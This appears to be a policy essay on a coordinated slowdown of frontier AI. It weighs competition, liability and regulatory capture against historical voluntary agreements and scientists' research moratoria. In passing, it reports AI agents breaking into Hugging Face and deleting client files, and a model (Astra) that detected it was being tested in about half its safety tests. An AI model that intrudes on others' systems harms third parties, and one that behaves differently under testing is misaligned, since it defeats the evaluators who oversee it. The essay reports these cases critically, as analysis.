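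Government backing adds little legitimacy to rules that the government keeps secret. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that a few executives and officials are making the decisions in private. She cites a poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction until safeguards were in place. In September a coalition asked the administration to publish its confidential framework for reviewing frontier models, in a letter on the website of the advocacy group ARI (2026).

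The usual reply is that voluntary rules often become law later. California did this with the main Seoul promise in SB 53, a 2025 law that requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines if they don't follow it. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* treats voluntary commitments, government testing and state laws as building blocks for a federal system. Crowell & Moring points out that the FRONTIER Act already contains many of the Accord's principles.

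The record fits both views. The companies that signed in July 2023 meant their promises to last until regulation covered much the same issues. More than three years later, Congress has not passed such a law, though several states have. The promises may not have caused the delay, since Congress is slow to regulate technology in general.

The reply is also weak for a slowdown because the states have so far mostly made law out of companies' promises to test, publish and report. Legislators cannot do the same with a common limit on pace until the companies write one, and the Accord contains no such limit. Amodei himself wrote in September that the most effective way to pace development was to regulate all US frontier companies.

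Congress could let the companies write the rules and still limit the delay by setting a default. A law might impose a 90-day wait starting on a fixed date unless a regulator had already approved an industry rule at least as strict. The companies would have a reason to write their own rule quickly, and the threat of regulation would no longer depend on whether the president favored it. A friendly regulator could still approve a weak rule, so outsiders would need the right to challenge the approval in court.

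## The case against having any coordinator

Some critics reject a common pace for AI development because they think any slowdown would do more harm than good. Others might accept a slowdown but do not trust the companies asking for one to run it. Both groups oppose a pact between AI companies, but they would disagree about a law that limited the pace.

### What competition brings and what delay costs

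Opponents of any slowdown first point to the benefits of competition. Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, said in March 2026 that the US was "blessed" to have at least five frontier labs, whose models overtook one another on some test every week, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). Nvidia's Jensen Huang, whose company sells chips to these labs, thinks AI companies should "run as fast as they can", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (2026).

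Competition may also make a country more resilient. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns against a "digital monoculture" in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*. If every developer followed the same safety standard and the standard missed a danger, all their models could share the flaw. But CSET expects the industry to become less competitive if nobody intervenes, because the largest companies control the computing power, data and distribution that others need. Its argument therefore supports government action to keep the market open.

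A slowdown could lead to deaths by delaying medical advances. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* raises the question of how far an 18-month pause would set back cancer cures. Nobody knows, but a rough calculation shows that the dispute depends on how much a slowdown would reduce the risk of human extinction. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year. If faster AI progress would prevent a tenth of those deaths, an 18-month delay would lead to 1.5 million deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, reducing the risk of extinction by 0.02 percentage points would save roughly as many lives on average. Anyone who thinks a slowdown would reduce that risk by a full percentage point should therefore accept the delay, but someone who thinks the danger is imaginary, or that a slowdown would not reduce it, has no such reason to accept 1.5 million deaths.

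The true loss from a slowdown may be smaller, since people would keep the models they already have. Luisa Rodriguez argues in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that today's models could still transform science and medicine.

Opponents also doubt that anyone could choose the right speed. Gail Slater, then head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, warned in 2025 that premature regulation can hurt a young industry (Vasant, 2025, *US DOJ's Slater warns against regulating AI, says antitrust is better tool*). Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues on ChinaTalk that nobody can measure the frontier, although he still prefers pacing to a pause. A coordinator with poor measurements might slow harmless work or keep limits in place after the danger had passed.

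### Can each company make its own models safe?

Mark Zuckerberg accepts that AI has to be safe but sees no need for a common limit. Three days after Amodei's September essay, he wrote that every lab had the "responsibility and incentive" to go at whatever pace safe training required (Associated Press, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026). He thinks customers will choose models they can trust, so "any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind" (Thomas, *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development*, 2026). Companies also face lawsuits if their models cause harm. Zuckerberg's example is Meta's AI agent Muse, which the company held back for several months to improve its security, without asking its rivals to do the same.

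Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division before Slater, takes a similar view. He said in an interview that Mondaq quotes that AI companies "do not need to coordinate in order to deliver safe and secure products". He does not object to genuine cooperation on safety, which he thinks the law already allows.

Competition works well against faults that customers notice. If an agent deletes a client's files, the client can switch to another company. But the market doesn't price harm to outsiders. The agents that broke into Hugging Face hurt other companies, and OpenAI's customers had little reason to pay extra to prevent that. Economists call such harm an externality, and it is the usual argument for regulating pollution. Lawfare adds that competition already encourages AI developers to cut corners on safety.

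Rodriguez points out that competition can also lead a company to weaken its own safeguards. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Rodriguez also reports that OpenAI slowed its work on Astra in August, and that in about half of the safety tests that followed, the model detected that it was being tested. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway. Muse's delay shows that a company will postpone a product to fix a known weakness, but Astra's release suggests that it may not wait when nobody knows how to determine whether the product is safe.

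### Whether liability is enough

Liability could make companies pay for harm to outsiders. Lina Khan, the former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, argues that law enforcers can already charge companies and their chief executives over "dangerous, unvetted, or defective products", according to Common Dreams' *AI Firms Can and Must Face Liability for 'Dangerous, Unvetted Products'*. LawAI considers liability indispensable because experts disagree deeply about the risks. Legislators who limit the pace of AI development must decide in advance how dangerous AI is, whereas liability lets a company act on its own judgement and pay for the harm if it is wrong.

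But a few weeks before Zuckerberg cited liability as a reason to trust AI companies, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims by US states that it designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. The settlement may make other companies more careful, but it came after the alleged harm.

Someone also has to bring the case. Khan thinks Hugging Face is unlikely to sue OpenAI because Nvidia, which has agreed to buy Hugging Face, wants OpenAI to continue at full speed. Public enforcers could act instead, although Khan doubts that the current FTC is independent of President Trump.

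A company cannot pay more in damages than it is worth. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, but a company worth $1 trillion can lose at most that amount, so its own expected loss is only $10 billion. It would have no financial reason to spend $20 billion removing the risk, even though doing so would save everyone else far more.

In his November essay, Amodei rejected the view that liability alone could ensure safety and called for regulation as well. He would hold AI companies responsible for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, so a careful company might owe nothing after a disaster. Zvi Mowshowitz, who often criticises Anthropic, agrees that liability is vital but not enough.

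### Why critics distrust a slowdown run by companies

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, said in September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. The Indian Express reports that he was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Regulation can make it expensive for new companies to enter a market, and an exemption can let established companies stop competing with each other. Ferguson argued that the two together would insulate the established companies' "incumbency from challenge".

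Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, wrote that the rules for such an important technology could not come from "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". Gomez has a commercial interest too. *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he gave this warning in June, and it could help Cohere win customers from the American companies whose motives he questions.

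The charge of regulatory capture goes beyond the waiver. Eric Miller, a technology adviser, argues in *Anthropic Armageddon* (Washington Examiner, 2026) that only rich companies could afford the tests Amodei wants, and that a ten-person start-up could not cope with complex rules. He also expects restrictions on open models, which anyone can download and run, to push customers towards companies like Anthropic. Miller compares this to letting brand-name drug makers design the approval process for generics.

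Safety standards give established companies a subtler advantage. *The “Safety” Cartel*, published in the newsletter aicentral, points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence whether and when a rival's model passes it. Its main example is Project Glasswing, an Anthropic consortium that used the model Mythos to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Anthropic let members use Mythos while still withholding it from the public. This may have been a sensible way to repair software before attackers found the flaws, but it also gave members a model their competitors could not buy.

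Many of these critics would accept public rules. Khan calls self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" and wants Congress to legislate, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). She compares AI to railroads, pharmaceuticals and nuclear power, all of which the US regulated. In 2024 she opposed shielding large "national champions" from regulation, arguing that such protection slows innovation, according to Mintz's *FTC Chair Khan* (2024). Hanley and Rao also oppose the exemption but want the government to lead.

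The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of unnamed antitrust experts, found almost no support for Congress granting a special antitrust exemption. One respondent cited a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought the major developers had shown they lacked the right incentives, and concluded that government should regulate AI in advance. These objections apply to companies controlling the pace of development, not to a limit set by government. It is less clear whether Ferguson would object to such a limit, because he left AI policy to the president.

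### The planned share offerings

Amodei published his September essay while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a target valuation of $2 trillion, according to TheWrap. Carolina Milanesi, a technology analyst, told the site that investors would be paying for Anthropic's credibility on safety and that the essay strengthened it. TheWrap adds that calling for a slowdown could lower Wall Street's expectations of how fast Anthropic should move, which would be convenient given its enormous research costs.

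The explanation fits OpenAI less well. On the day he endorsed Amodei's essay, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would delay its own share offering because of safety concerns.

A self-interested claim can still be true, and METR's assessment supports Amodei's claim that AI is speeding up its own development. There is also evidence that people inside Anthropic are sincere. Jacob Coxon, a researcher there, resigned shortly before the essay appeared and, according to The Indian Express, said that one reason was AI developers' sincere belief that the technology might wipe out humanity this decade. The developers could still be wrong, but investor relations alone would not explain his resignation.

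### Who would bear the costs

Amodei answered the charge of regulatory capture in a post on X, writing that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow frontier companies while helping smaller competitors. California's SB 53, the safety law that Anthropic supported, exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. Anthropic's preferred pace limit would apply to the very best models and not to companies that are catching up.

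Such exemptions address Miller's point about the ten-person start-up. They help less once a challenger grows past the threshold, so the kind of burden a rule imposes also matters. Suppose audits and paperwork cost each covered company $50 million a year. A company with $500 million in revenue would spend 10% of it on compliance, while one with $50 billion would spend 0.1%. A 90-day wait that applied only to the strongest models would have the opposite effect, because the leader would give up the most and its challengers could close the gap. Heavy paperwork with no real limit on pace would therefore look like capture, unlike a strict limit on the leaders, which would look like restraint.

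But the more a rule exempts challengers, the sooner they reach the frontier and the less time the slowdown gains. The limit would eventually have to cover them too, and extending it then would not by itself be a sign of capture.

The draft bill that Anthropic showed members of Congress in the autumn is a harder test of its intentions. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only if there were a foreseeable risk that it would soon cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and only a federal judge could order the halt. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that none of the incidents AI companies have disclosed did that much damage.

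Ferguson and Miller fear regulation that is too burdensome for small companies, but Anthropic's leaked draft bill requires fairly little even of large ones. A weak bill can also be a form of regulatory capture if it is meant to replace stronger rules. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz accuses Anthropic's policy team of protecting the company's business at the expense of safety. Charlie Bullock, whom he quotes, calls the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, especially on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns. Bullock also sees an innocent reason to limit those powers, since a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse them.

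Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the company would revise the parts that override state laws. He also said the company was still working out whether the ideas in Amodei's pacing essay could become legislation, as Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. The suspicion of capture would be weaker if a later draft included a waiting period strict enough to slow Anthropic itself. Anthropic postponed a training run in November, which already counts against that suspicion.

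Companies' lobbying matters more than their public statements. Altman told Congress that regulation was "essential", but within 15 months he was lobbying against a minor safety provision, according to the AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*. Amodei's September essay asked for a narrow waiver for "certain kinds of safety conversations". Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Companies that mainly wanted to reduce the danger should be willing to accept limits written by someone else, even without an exemption in return.

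Profits during a slowdown would provide further evidence. A cartel limits its members' output so that they can charge more. AI companies could also profit from training fewer models, because training is expensive. The slowdown would look like restraint if they spent the savings on safety research and their prices kept falling, but Ferguson's suspicion would look justified if prices rose and the savings went to shareholders.

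## Do voluntary industry agreements change what companies do?

Supporters of a slowdown led by AI companies hope that a shared fear of disaster will make the companies keep their promises. Companies in several other industries have made promises to each other out of a similar fear, and researchers have measured what some of those promises achieved. Chemical makers promised to pollute less, nuclear operators to run their plants more safely, soy traders to stop buying from newly cleared parts of the Amazon, and makers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers.

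Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, discusses three ways such promises can fail. The worst companies may join to hide behind the good name of the others (adverse selection). Members may sign the rules but make little effort to follow them (moral hazard). Other companies may stay outside and free-ride on the industry's better reputation.

### Chemical makers and Responsible Care

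In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The accident hurt the reputation of every chemical company, because most Americans did not distinguish between them. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Jennifer Nash, who studied such codes, notes that trade associations have imposed them only in industries that the public distrusts or considers unsafe.

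Responsible Care's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but did not set the results companies had to achieve. The pollution code, for example, called for ongoing reductions in waste but let each company choose their size, so a company could in principle comply by saving office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and its chief executive signed the result, but nobody outside the company had to check it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member, but it never did so over the codes in the programme's first decade.

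King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme worked without penalties. They used the toxic emissions reports that American factories must file with the government, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of the companies belonged to the programme. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of that size in the same branch of the industry.

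Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to join, as adverse selection predicts. Members improved no faster than non-members, and in the main comparison they improved more slowly. After the programme began, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by less than 2 among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped non-members more, by drawing public attention to them.

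The study is better evidence that Responsible Care failed to help than that it did harm. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, members' slower progress relative to the industry was no longer statistically significant. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully at the start, which would make them look dirtier than they were. Without a comparison group, though, an industry could easily claim success for such a programme. Total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the decade, and the association could have credited Responsible Care with the fall.

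A harder problem is that companies choose whether to join. A company might join because it already plans to clean up or because it is struggling to, so its later record is weak evidence of the programme's effect. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, addressed this by looking at the pressures on a company's other plants. Suppose local rules force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Dow then has more reason to join Responsible Care, because it will have to do some of the work anyway, but the New Jersey rules do not directly affect its plant in Louisiana. If companies in Dow's position join more often, and their plants elsewhere become cleaner, membership is the likely reason.

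In an early version of the study, which covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, members' plants did not reduce their pollution compared with non-members' equivalent plants. In some of the calculations, members' air pollution rose by 7% to 9% relative to non-members', after adjusting for plant size and the toxicity of the chemicals. The published version, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), used a sample of 3,278 plants and put the average increase in members' toxicity-weighted pollution, relative to non-members', at about 16%.

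King and Lenox suggest that joining a programme against pollution may lead a company to pollute more because membership works as a kind of insurance. It makes careful and careless companies look alike from outside, and it lets a company argue after an accident that it was following accepted practice. With less public pressure, a member may then make less effort.

Responsible Care seems to have done better at preventing accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), Finger and Gamper-Rabindran applied a similar method to 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership reduced the likelihood of accidents by more than two-thirds. The difference makes sense, since an explosion destroys a company's own equipment, injures its staff and makes the news, while most people won't notice if a plant releases a little more of a chemical each year. Companies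 may therefore have used the programme to get better at preventing accidents they already wanted to avoid.

The industry has since changed the programme. In 2002 its trade association responded to critics by pointing to a new management system and a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* reports that from 2005 every member needed certification by an independent third party. The pollution studies end before that change, so their findings apply to a programme in which companies assessed themselves. Much of AI safety still relies on self-assessment, although the signatories of the White House Accord have promised to hire outside auditors.

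### Nuclear operators and one another's accidents

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year, and every company that ran a nuclear plant joined.

INPO sends teams to inspect its members' plants. Many of the inspectors work at other companies' plants, so they know the technology and recognise bad habits. They watch the staff at work, grade the plant and report to the company's chief executive. INPO keeps the grades from the public but shares them with the heads of the other member companies, which embarrasses those with the lowest grades. The industry's mutual insurer also takes the grades into account when it sets premiums, so a poor grade can cost a company money.

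INPO also gets leverage from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants and can close them. King and Lenox report that, by the time of their study, INPO had twice given the NRC its assessment of a member. The NRC then carried out its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown.

The history of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania suggests that INPO needed this help. INPO criticised the plant's management for years, but little changed. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's leaders bluntly that the company's management was at fault, and the chairman and president both left in 1988.

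In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the main study of INPO, Joseph Rees explained that the companies were willing to police each other because another serious accident anywhere in the country could turn the public and the government against nuclear power as a whole. Well-run companies therefore had a direct interest in how the worst-run ones behaved. Rees considered INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

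His claim is hard to prove. Researchers could compare members of Responsible Care with non-members, but every nuclear operator joined INPO, so there is no comparison group. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger mention this as a general problem with programmes that a whole industry adopts at once. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, which must account for some of the improvement.

AI companies have some of the same reasons to police each other that nuclear companies had. The Hugging Face attack raised questions about Anthropic and Google as well as OpenAI, and a worse incident could bring harsh regulation for all of them. But nuclear companies that ignored INPO could be punished by the NRC, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Nuclear companies also competed much less with each other, largely because of government regulation, so a plant manager could show an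 inspector from another company how everything worked without losing customers. At an AI company, an inspector from a rival would see the research that gives the company its lead, so the inspectors would have to come from somewhere else.

### Soy traders and the Amazon

The most successful of the four agreements began with a campaign rather than an accident. In May 2006 Greenpeace linked three American commodity traders, Cargill, Bunge and ADM, to the clearing of millions of hectares of the Amazon. Retailers and environmental groups pressured the traders, and some threatened boycotts. By July two trade associations, whose members handled about 90% of the region's soy trade, had announced the Amazon Soy Moratorium. Their members would not buy soy grown on newly cleared Amazon land.

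A working group of traders, environmental organisations and government agencies checked compliance. Every year it ordered maps of soy fields and compared them with the government's satellite images of deforestation. By the 2018–19 season, the monitored area equalled 98% of the soy area, according to Rausch in *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium*. The working group used Brazil's property register to identify the farms responsible, then put them on a list that traders had to consult before buying. Farms on the list lost access to nearly all the big buyers.

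*Brazil's Soy Moratorium* (Gibbs, Rausch and colleagues, 2015) found that almost 30% of new soy fields in the Brazilian Amazon had replaced forest in the two years before the moratorium. By 2014 the share had fallen to about 1%, although farmers had added 1.3 million hectares of soy in the meantime. In the Cerrado, a neighbouring savanna that the moratorium did not cover, between 11% and 23% of new soy fields replaced natural vegetation each year from 2007 to 2013.

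Gibbs and colleagues also found that in the state of Mato Grosso, at least 627 soy farms had cleared forest illegally since the moratorium began, but traders had excluded only 115 for violating it. The comparison somewhat favors the moratorium, because the law covered a farmer's whole property and the moratorium covered only the part planted with soy. Even so, it suggests that a private rule with reliable checks can work better than a law that the government enforces unevenly.

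Deforestation was falling for other reasons too. The government had created new reserves and increased its penalties, and crop prices fell later in the decade. Heilmayr, Rausch and colleagues (2020), in *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation*, separated these causes with three comparisons:

1. They compared deforestation before and after 2006.
2. They compared land in the Amazon that is suitable for soy with land that is not. Most government policies affected both kinds of land, but the moratorium should mainly have affected the first. Deforestation fell by 0.98 percentage points a year more on the suitable land.
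3. They made the same comparison in the Cerrado, where the moratorium did not apply. Suitable land there also did better, by 0.42 points, so something other than the moratorium must have caused part of the difference in the Amazon.

In the full model, which combined the comparisons and controlled for other differences, the estimated effect of the moratorium was a fall of 0.66 points a year. Deforestation on the land at risk was about 35% lower than it would otherwise have been, which saved some 18,000 square kilometres of forest in ten years. The margin of error is wide, from 9,000 to 27,000 square kilometres, but even the low figure is substantial. The agreement accounted for about a quarter of the total decline in deforestation on this land, and other causes, including government action, accounted for the rest.

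The moratorium worked only where someone could identify violators. Heilmayr and colleagues found that it reduced deforestation by 1.5 percentage points a year where the working group monitored the fields and farmers had registered their properties, but had no significant effect where neither was true. Registration alone, without the threat of losing buyers, had no measurable effect either. The traders' penalty therefore depended on government satellite data and property records.

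Heilmayr and colleagues found no sign that soy farmers had moved their clearing to the nearby Cerrado or to their other land, but could not rule out effects further away.

### How the soy agreement ended

Soy farmers had long complained that the moratorium was stricter than the law, which lets many landowners in the Amazon clear 20% of their property. In August 2025 Brazil's competition authority, CADE, announced an interim measure against the agreement and an investigation into an alleged cartel (CADE, 2025). It accused 30 soy exporters, according to All About Feed's *Brazil soy pact overturned*.

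The pact's legal status then changed several times within months. A federal judge restored it a week later and called the order "disproportionate and premature", according to AFP's *Brazil court restores Amazon-protecting soy moratorium* (2025). At the end of September, the authority's tribunal upheld the order but delayed it until January 1, 2026, CADE reported. In November, *ADI 7774 TPI / MT* (2025), a decision by Justice Flávio Dino of the Supreme Federal Court (STF), suspended all court and administrative cases about the moratorium.

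By then a more urgent threat had come from Mato Grosso, Brazil's largest soy-producing state, which had passed a law taking tax benefits away from companies in agreements stricter than national environmental law. The change took effect on January 1, 2026. Within days the traders' association, Abiove, told the state that it and many of its members were leaving the pact, according to Reuters' *Major Brazilian grain traders quit Amazon conservation pact*.

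The Supreme Court ruled on August 12, too late to save the agreement. It held that the moratorium was constitutional, which spared traders billions of reais in possible damages. But it also allowed states to withhold tax benefits from companies that took part. Tribuna do Paraná's *STF valida moratória da soja e mantém restrições estaduais* quotes Dino's reasoning that companies are free to decide what they buy, but that the state need not serve their wishes. MLex's *Brazil's CADE closes Soy Moratorium cartel probe after Supreme Court ruling* (2026) reports that CADE closed its investigation after the ruling. Abiove's president said its members were not expected to rejoin, according to Reuters' *La Cour suprême du Brésil confirme la validité des lois*.

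The companies eventually won the argument about competition law, but by then they had given up the agreement because Mato Grosso had made it expensive. The evidence that they had behaved like a cartel was thin. In *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium*, Rausch, Reis and colleagues (2026) compared markets under the agreement with others nearby and found no systematic difference in the prices farmers received. They expect the end of the agreement to cause 1.4 million hectares of extra deforestation over ten years, give or take 0.67 million. The environmental group WWF funded the work and one of the researchers works for Greenpeace, so they are not neutral, but their forecast is in line with the earlier estimate of 1.8 million hectares saved in the first decade.

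A slowdown of AI could meet the same kind of opposition. A government that wanted faster development could weaken an agreement between AI companies without banning it, by refusing federal contracts to any company that joined. A state could also withdraw tax breaks from the company's data centres. The traders stayed in their agreement for nearly two decades, but most left within weeks once membership cost them money.

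### DNA makers that screen their customers

Some companies make DNA to order, and a customer could use it to build a dangerous virus. The leading makers therefore agreed to compare each order with the genetic sequences of known pathogens and to check who was buying. Several of them set up the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 to apply a common standard.

Loke, in *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, identifies two circumstances that helped. Four companies controlled 80% of the market, and large drug companies, which bought a great deal of DNA, pressed their suppliers to screen. Drug companies had reputations to protect and answered to regulators, so they had reason to care how their suppliers behaved. Loke notes that the guidance the US government later issued was weaker than either of the two standards the industry had drawn up, a rare case of companies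 asking more of themselves than the government did.

Suppliers outside the agreement are a more serious problem for DNA screening than for soy. If the traders in an agreement handle 90% of the soy, the remaining traders can buy only a limited amount from newly cleared land, so most of the forest is still safer. But someone who wants to make a weapon needs only one DNA supplier that doesn't screen its customers, and that supplier can also charge less and deliver sooner. Screening is therefore most useful against people who don't know of another supplier, and it becomes much more effective once every supplier has to do it.

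A slowdown of AI falls somewhere between the two. A slowdown by three of the five leading developers would reduce the pressure on everyone and might reduce accidents. But if the main danger is that a single developer loses control of a very capable model, one company outside the agreement is enough to cause it, as with DNA.

### What the working agreements had in common

Andrew King, who co-wrote the 2000 study, later said in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes have outside pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, an impartial check on compliance, and a forum for changing the rules. The four cases fit this description fairly well.

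| | Companies involved | Could outsiders see a breach? | Penalty for a breach | Cost of complying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Responsible Care before 2002** | Up to 160 of about 1,500 | Rarely; members graded themselves | Expulsion, never used | As much or as little as each company chose |
| **INPO** | All US nuclear operators | Industry inspectors could | Embarrassment, higher premiums, attention from the regulator | Considerable, but the same for everyone |
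| **Soy Moratorium** | Traders with about 90% of the Amazon trade | Yes, by satellite | Farmers lost their main buyers | Low until the tax change |
| **DNA screening** | Four companies with 80% of the market | Only by testing a supplier | Loss of large customers | Checks on each order |

Voluntary agreements clearly work better when a few companies make up most of an industry, because each can notice what the others do and each suffers directly if the industry loses the public's trust. But having few companies was not enough at Peach Bottom, where the owner ignored INPO until the regulator acted. The Criminology Research Council's *Policing pollution*, an Australian study of Responsible Care, similarly suggests that most companies may comply voluntarily only if someone forces the minority of free riders to comply.

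The table cannot show which condition matters most, because the conditions tend to occur together. The best evidence comes from within the soy agreement, where the rule and the traders were the same everywhere but monitoring varied. The benefits appeared only where there was a way to find violators. This supports King and Lenox's view that self-regulation needs "informed outsiders", people independent of the industry who know enough to judge it.

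### How much of this applies to AI

In the US, five or six companies matter in frontier AI, fewer than in any of the other industries except perhaps DNA synthesis. The soy agreement is also encouraging for people who want the AI companies to lead, because it came quickly. The traders agreed on terms about two months after Greenpeace published its report.

The cost of complying with an AI slowdown would be very different from the cost of complying with these earlier agreements. The soy agreement limited where farmers could plant, but not how much they could grow. Farmers had at least 9.7 million hectares of already cleared land, and the area under soy in the Amazon more than tripled while the moratorium was in force. Chemical companies that cut their emissions could go on making chemicals, and nuclear plants could go on selling electricity. An AI company that slows its research gives up some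 of the improvement that its future sales depend on. Its only possible equivalent of the cleared land is the income from selling models it has already built.

None of the four agreements tried to limit how fast an industry developed new technology, and few others have. Loke searched for cases in which private groups had restrained a dangerous technology and found only six that resembled AI closely enough to study. In the two most successful cases, the groups were made up of scientists rather than companies. American car makers once agreed on how to develop pollution controls, but the government sued them for using the agreement to delay cleaner cars.

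The four cases are therefore better evidence about safety practices than about pace. Companies could probably run a programme of inspections, incident reports and security standards like INPO's, especially if a regulator backed it. Responsible Care's apparent success in reducing accidents supports this, since AI companies also have their own reasons to prevent another break-in like the one at Hugging Face. A limit on pace is more like the promise on emissions, because a company can gain by breaking it and outsiders may not notice.

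The soy agreement suggests a way to enforce a limit that the AI companies have not proposed. The traders mainly promised to stop buying from farmers who broke the rule. In AI, suppliers such as chip makers and cloud providers could agree to stop serving any developer that exceeded a limit. There are few of these suppliers, and a developer could not easily replace them. But Greenpeace could threaten the traders with the loss of their customers, whereas the chip makers' best customers are the AI developers themselves. Nvidia, which sells most of the chips, has so far opposed a slowdown.

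## Did research moratoria led by scientists hold?

The soy, chemical and nuclear agreements changed how companies worked, but none required a company to stop developing something new. Scientists have asked one another to stop such work several times since 1939, when a few physicists tried to prevent publication of a discovery that could lead to atomic bombs. These halts are the closest precedents for a deliberate slowdown of AI research, although the scientists involved had much less money at stake.

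### Nuclear fission, 1939 and 1940

In January 1939, physicists in New York learned that a neutron, a particle found in atomic nuclei, can split a uranium atom. If each split (fission) released enough neutrons to split more atoms, the chain reaction might power a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, wanted to keep such results from Germany. When he suggested this to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, Fermi answered "Nuts!", according to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*.

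Szilard asked for a delay in publication, not a halt to experiments. At the end of March, he and his friends proposed to colleagues abroad that physicists keep sending papers to journals, which would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would share the manuscripts privately. The journals would record who made a discovery first, so scientists could keep a result quiet without losing credit for it.

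The plan to withhold fission papers nearly worked. Fermi disliked it but agreed to follow the majority, and the Columbia group asked the Physical Review, the main American physics journal, to delay publishing the group's papers. A rival group in Washington and two leading British physicists promised to cooperate, and Niels Bohr of Denmark went along despite his doubts. Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris, which had already published the finding that fission releases neutrons, did not agree.

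Joliot refused in early April. He objected to secrecy in principle, but he and his colleagues also doubted that everyone would keep to the pact, the kind of doubt that stops players from cooperating in a stag hunt game. As far as they knew, two refugees with little standing at Columbia had proposed it, and Fermi had written to Joliot in February about his own fission work without mentioning secrecy. The French might lose funding for research on nuclear power if they kept quiet while others published. They had also probably seen a news report that wrongly suggested an American group had beaten them to the discovery.

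After one refusal ended the plan, Columbia released its papers, and on April 22 the French published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission produces. Weart writes that this prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, which began to support nuclear research. The refusal therefore helped to start the race that Szilard feared.

The second attempt came after war broke out in Europe. In April 1940 Szilard asked a US government committee on uranium to impose secrecy, but the only response was an admiral's suggestion that the scientists censor themselves. In June the physicist Gregory Breit organized this self-censorship through a committee of the National Academy of Sciences. He persuaded journal editors to send him papers on fission before publication. His committee approved the harmless ones and circulated the rest to a few researchers, and Breit expected to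 publish those later with their original dates. Within a few weeks the committee controlled everything that American scientists published on fission.

The censorship came too late to stop a paper from Berkeley on the first step towards making plutonium, the material in the Nagasaki bomb. But the Columbia group had already withheld Fermi's finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. This makes carbon a suitable moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that a reactor's chain reaction can continue. German scientists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbs too many neutrons and turned to a much rarer material, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's result might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

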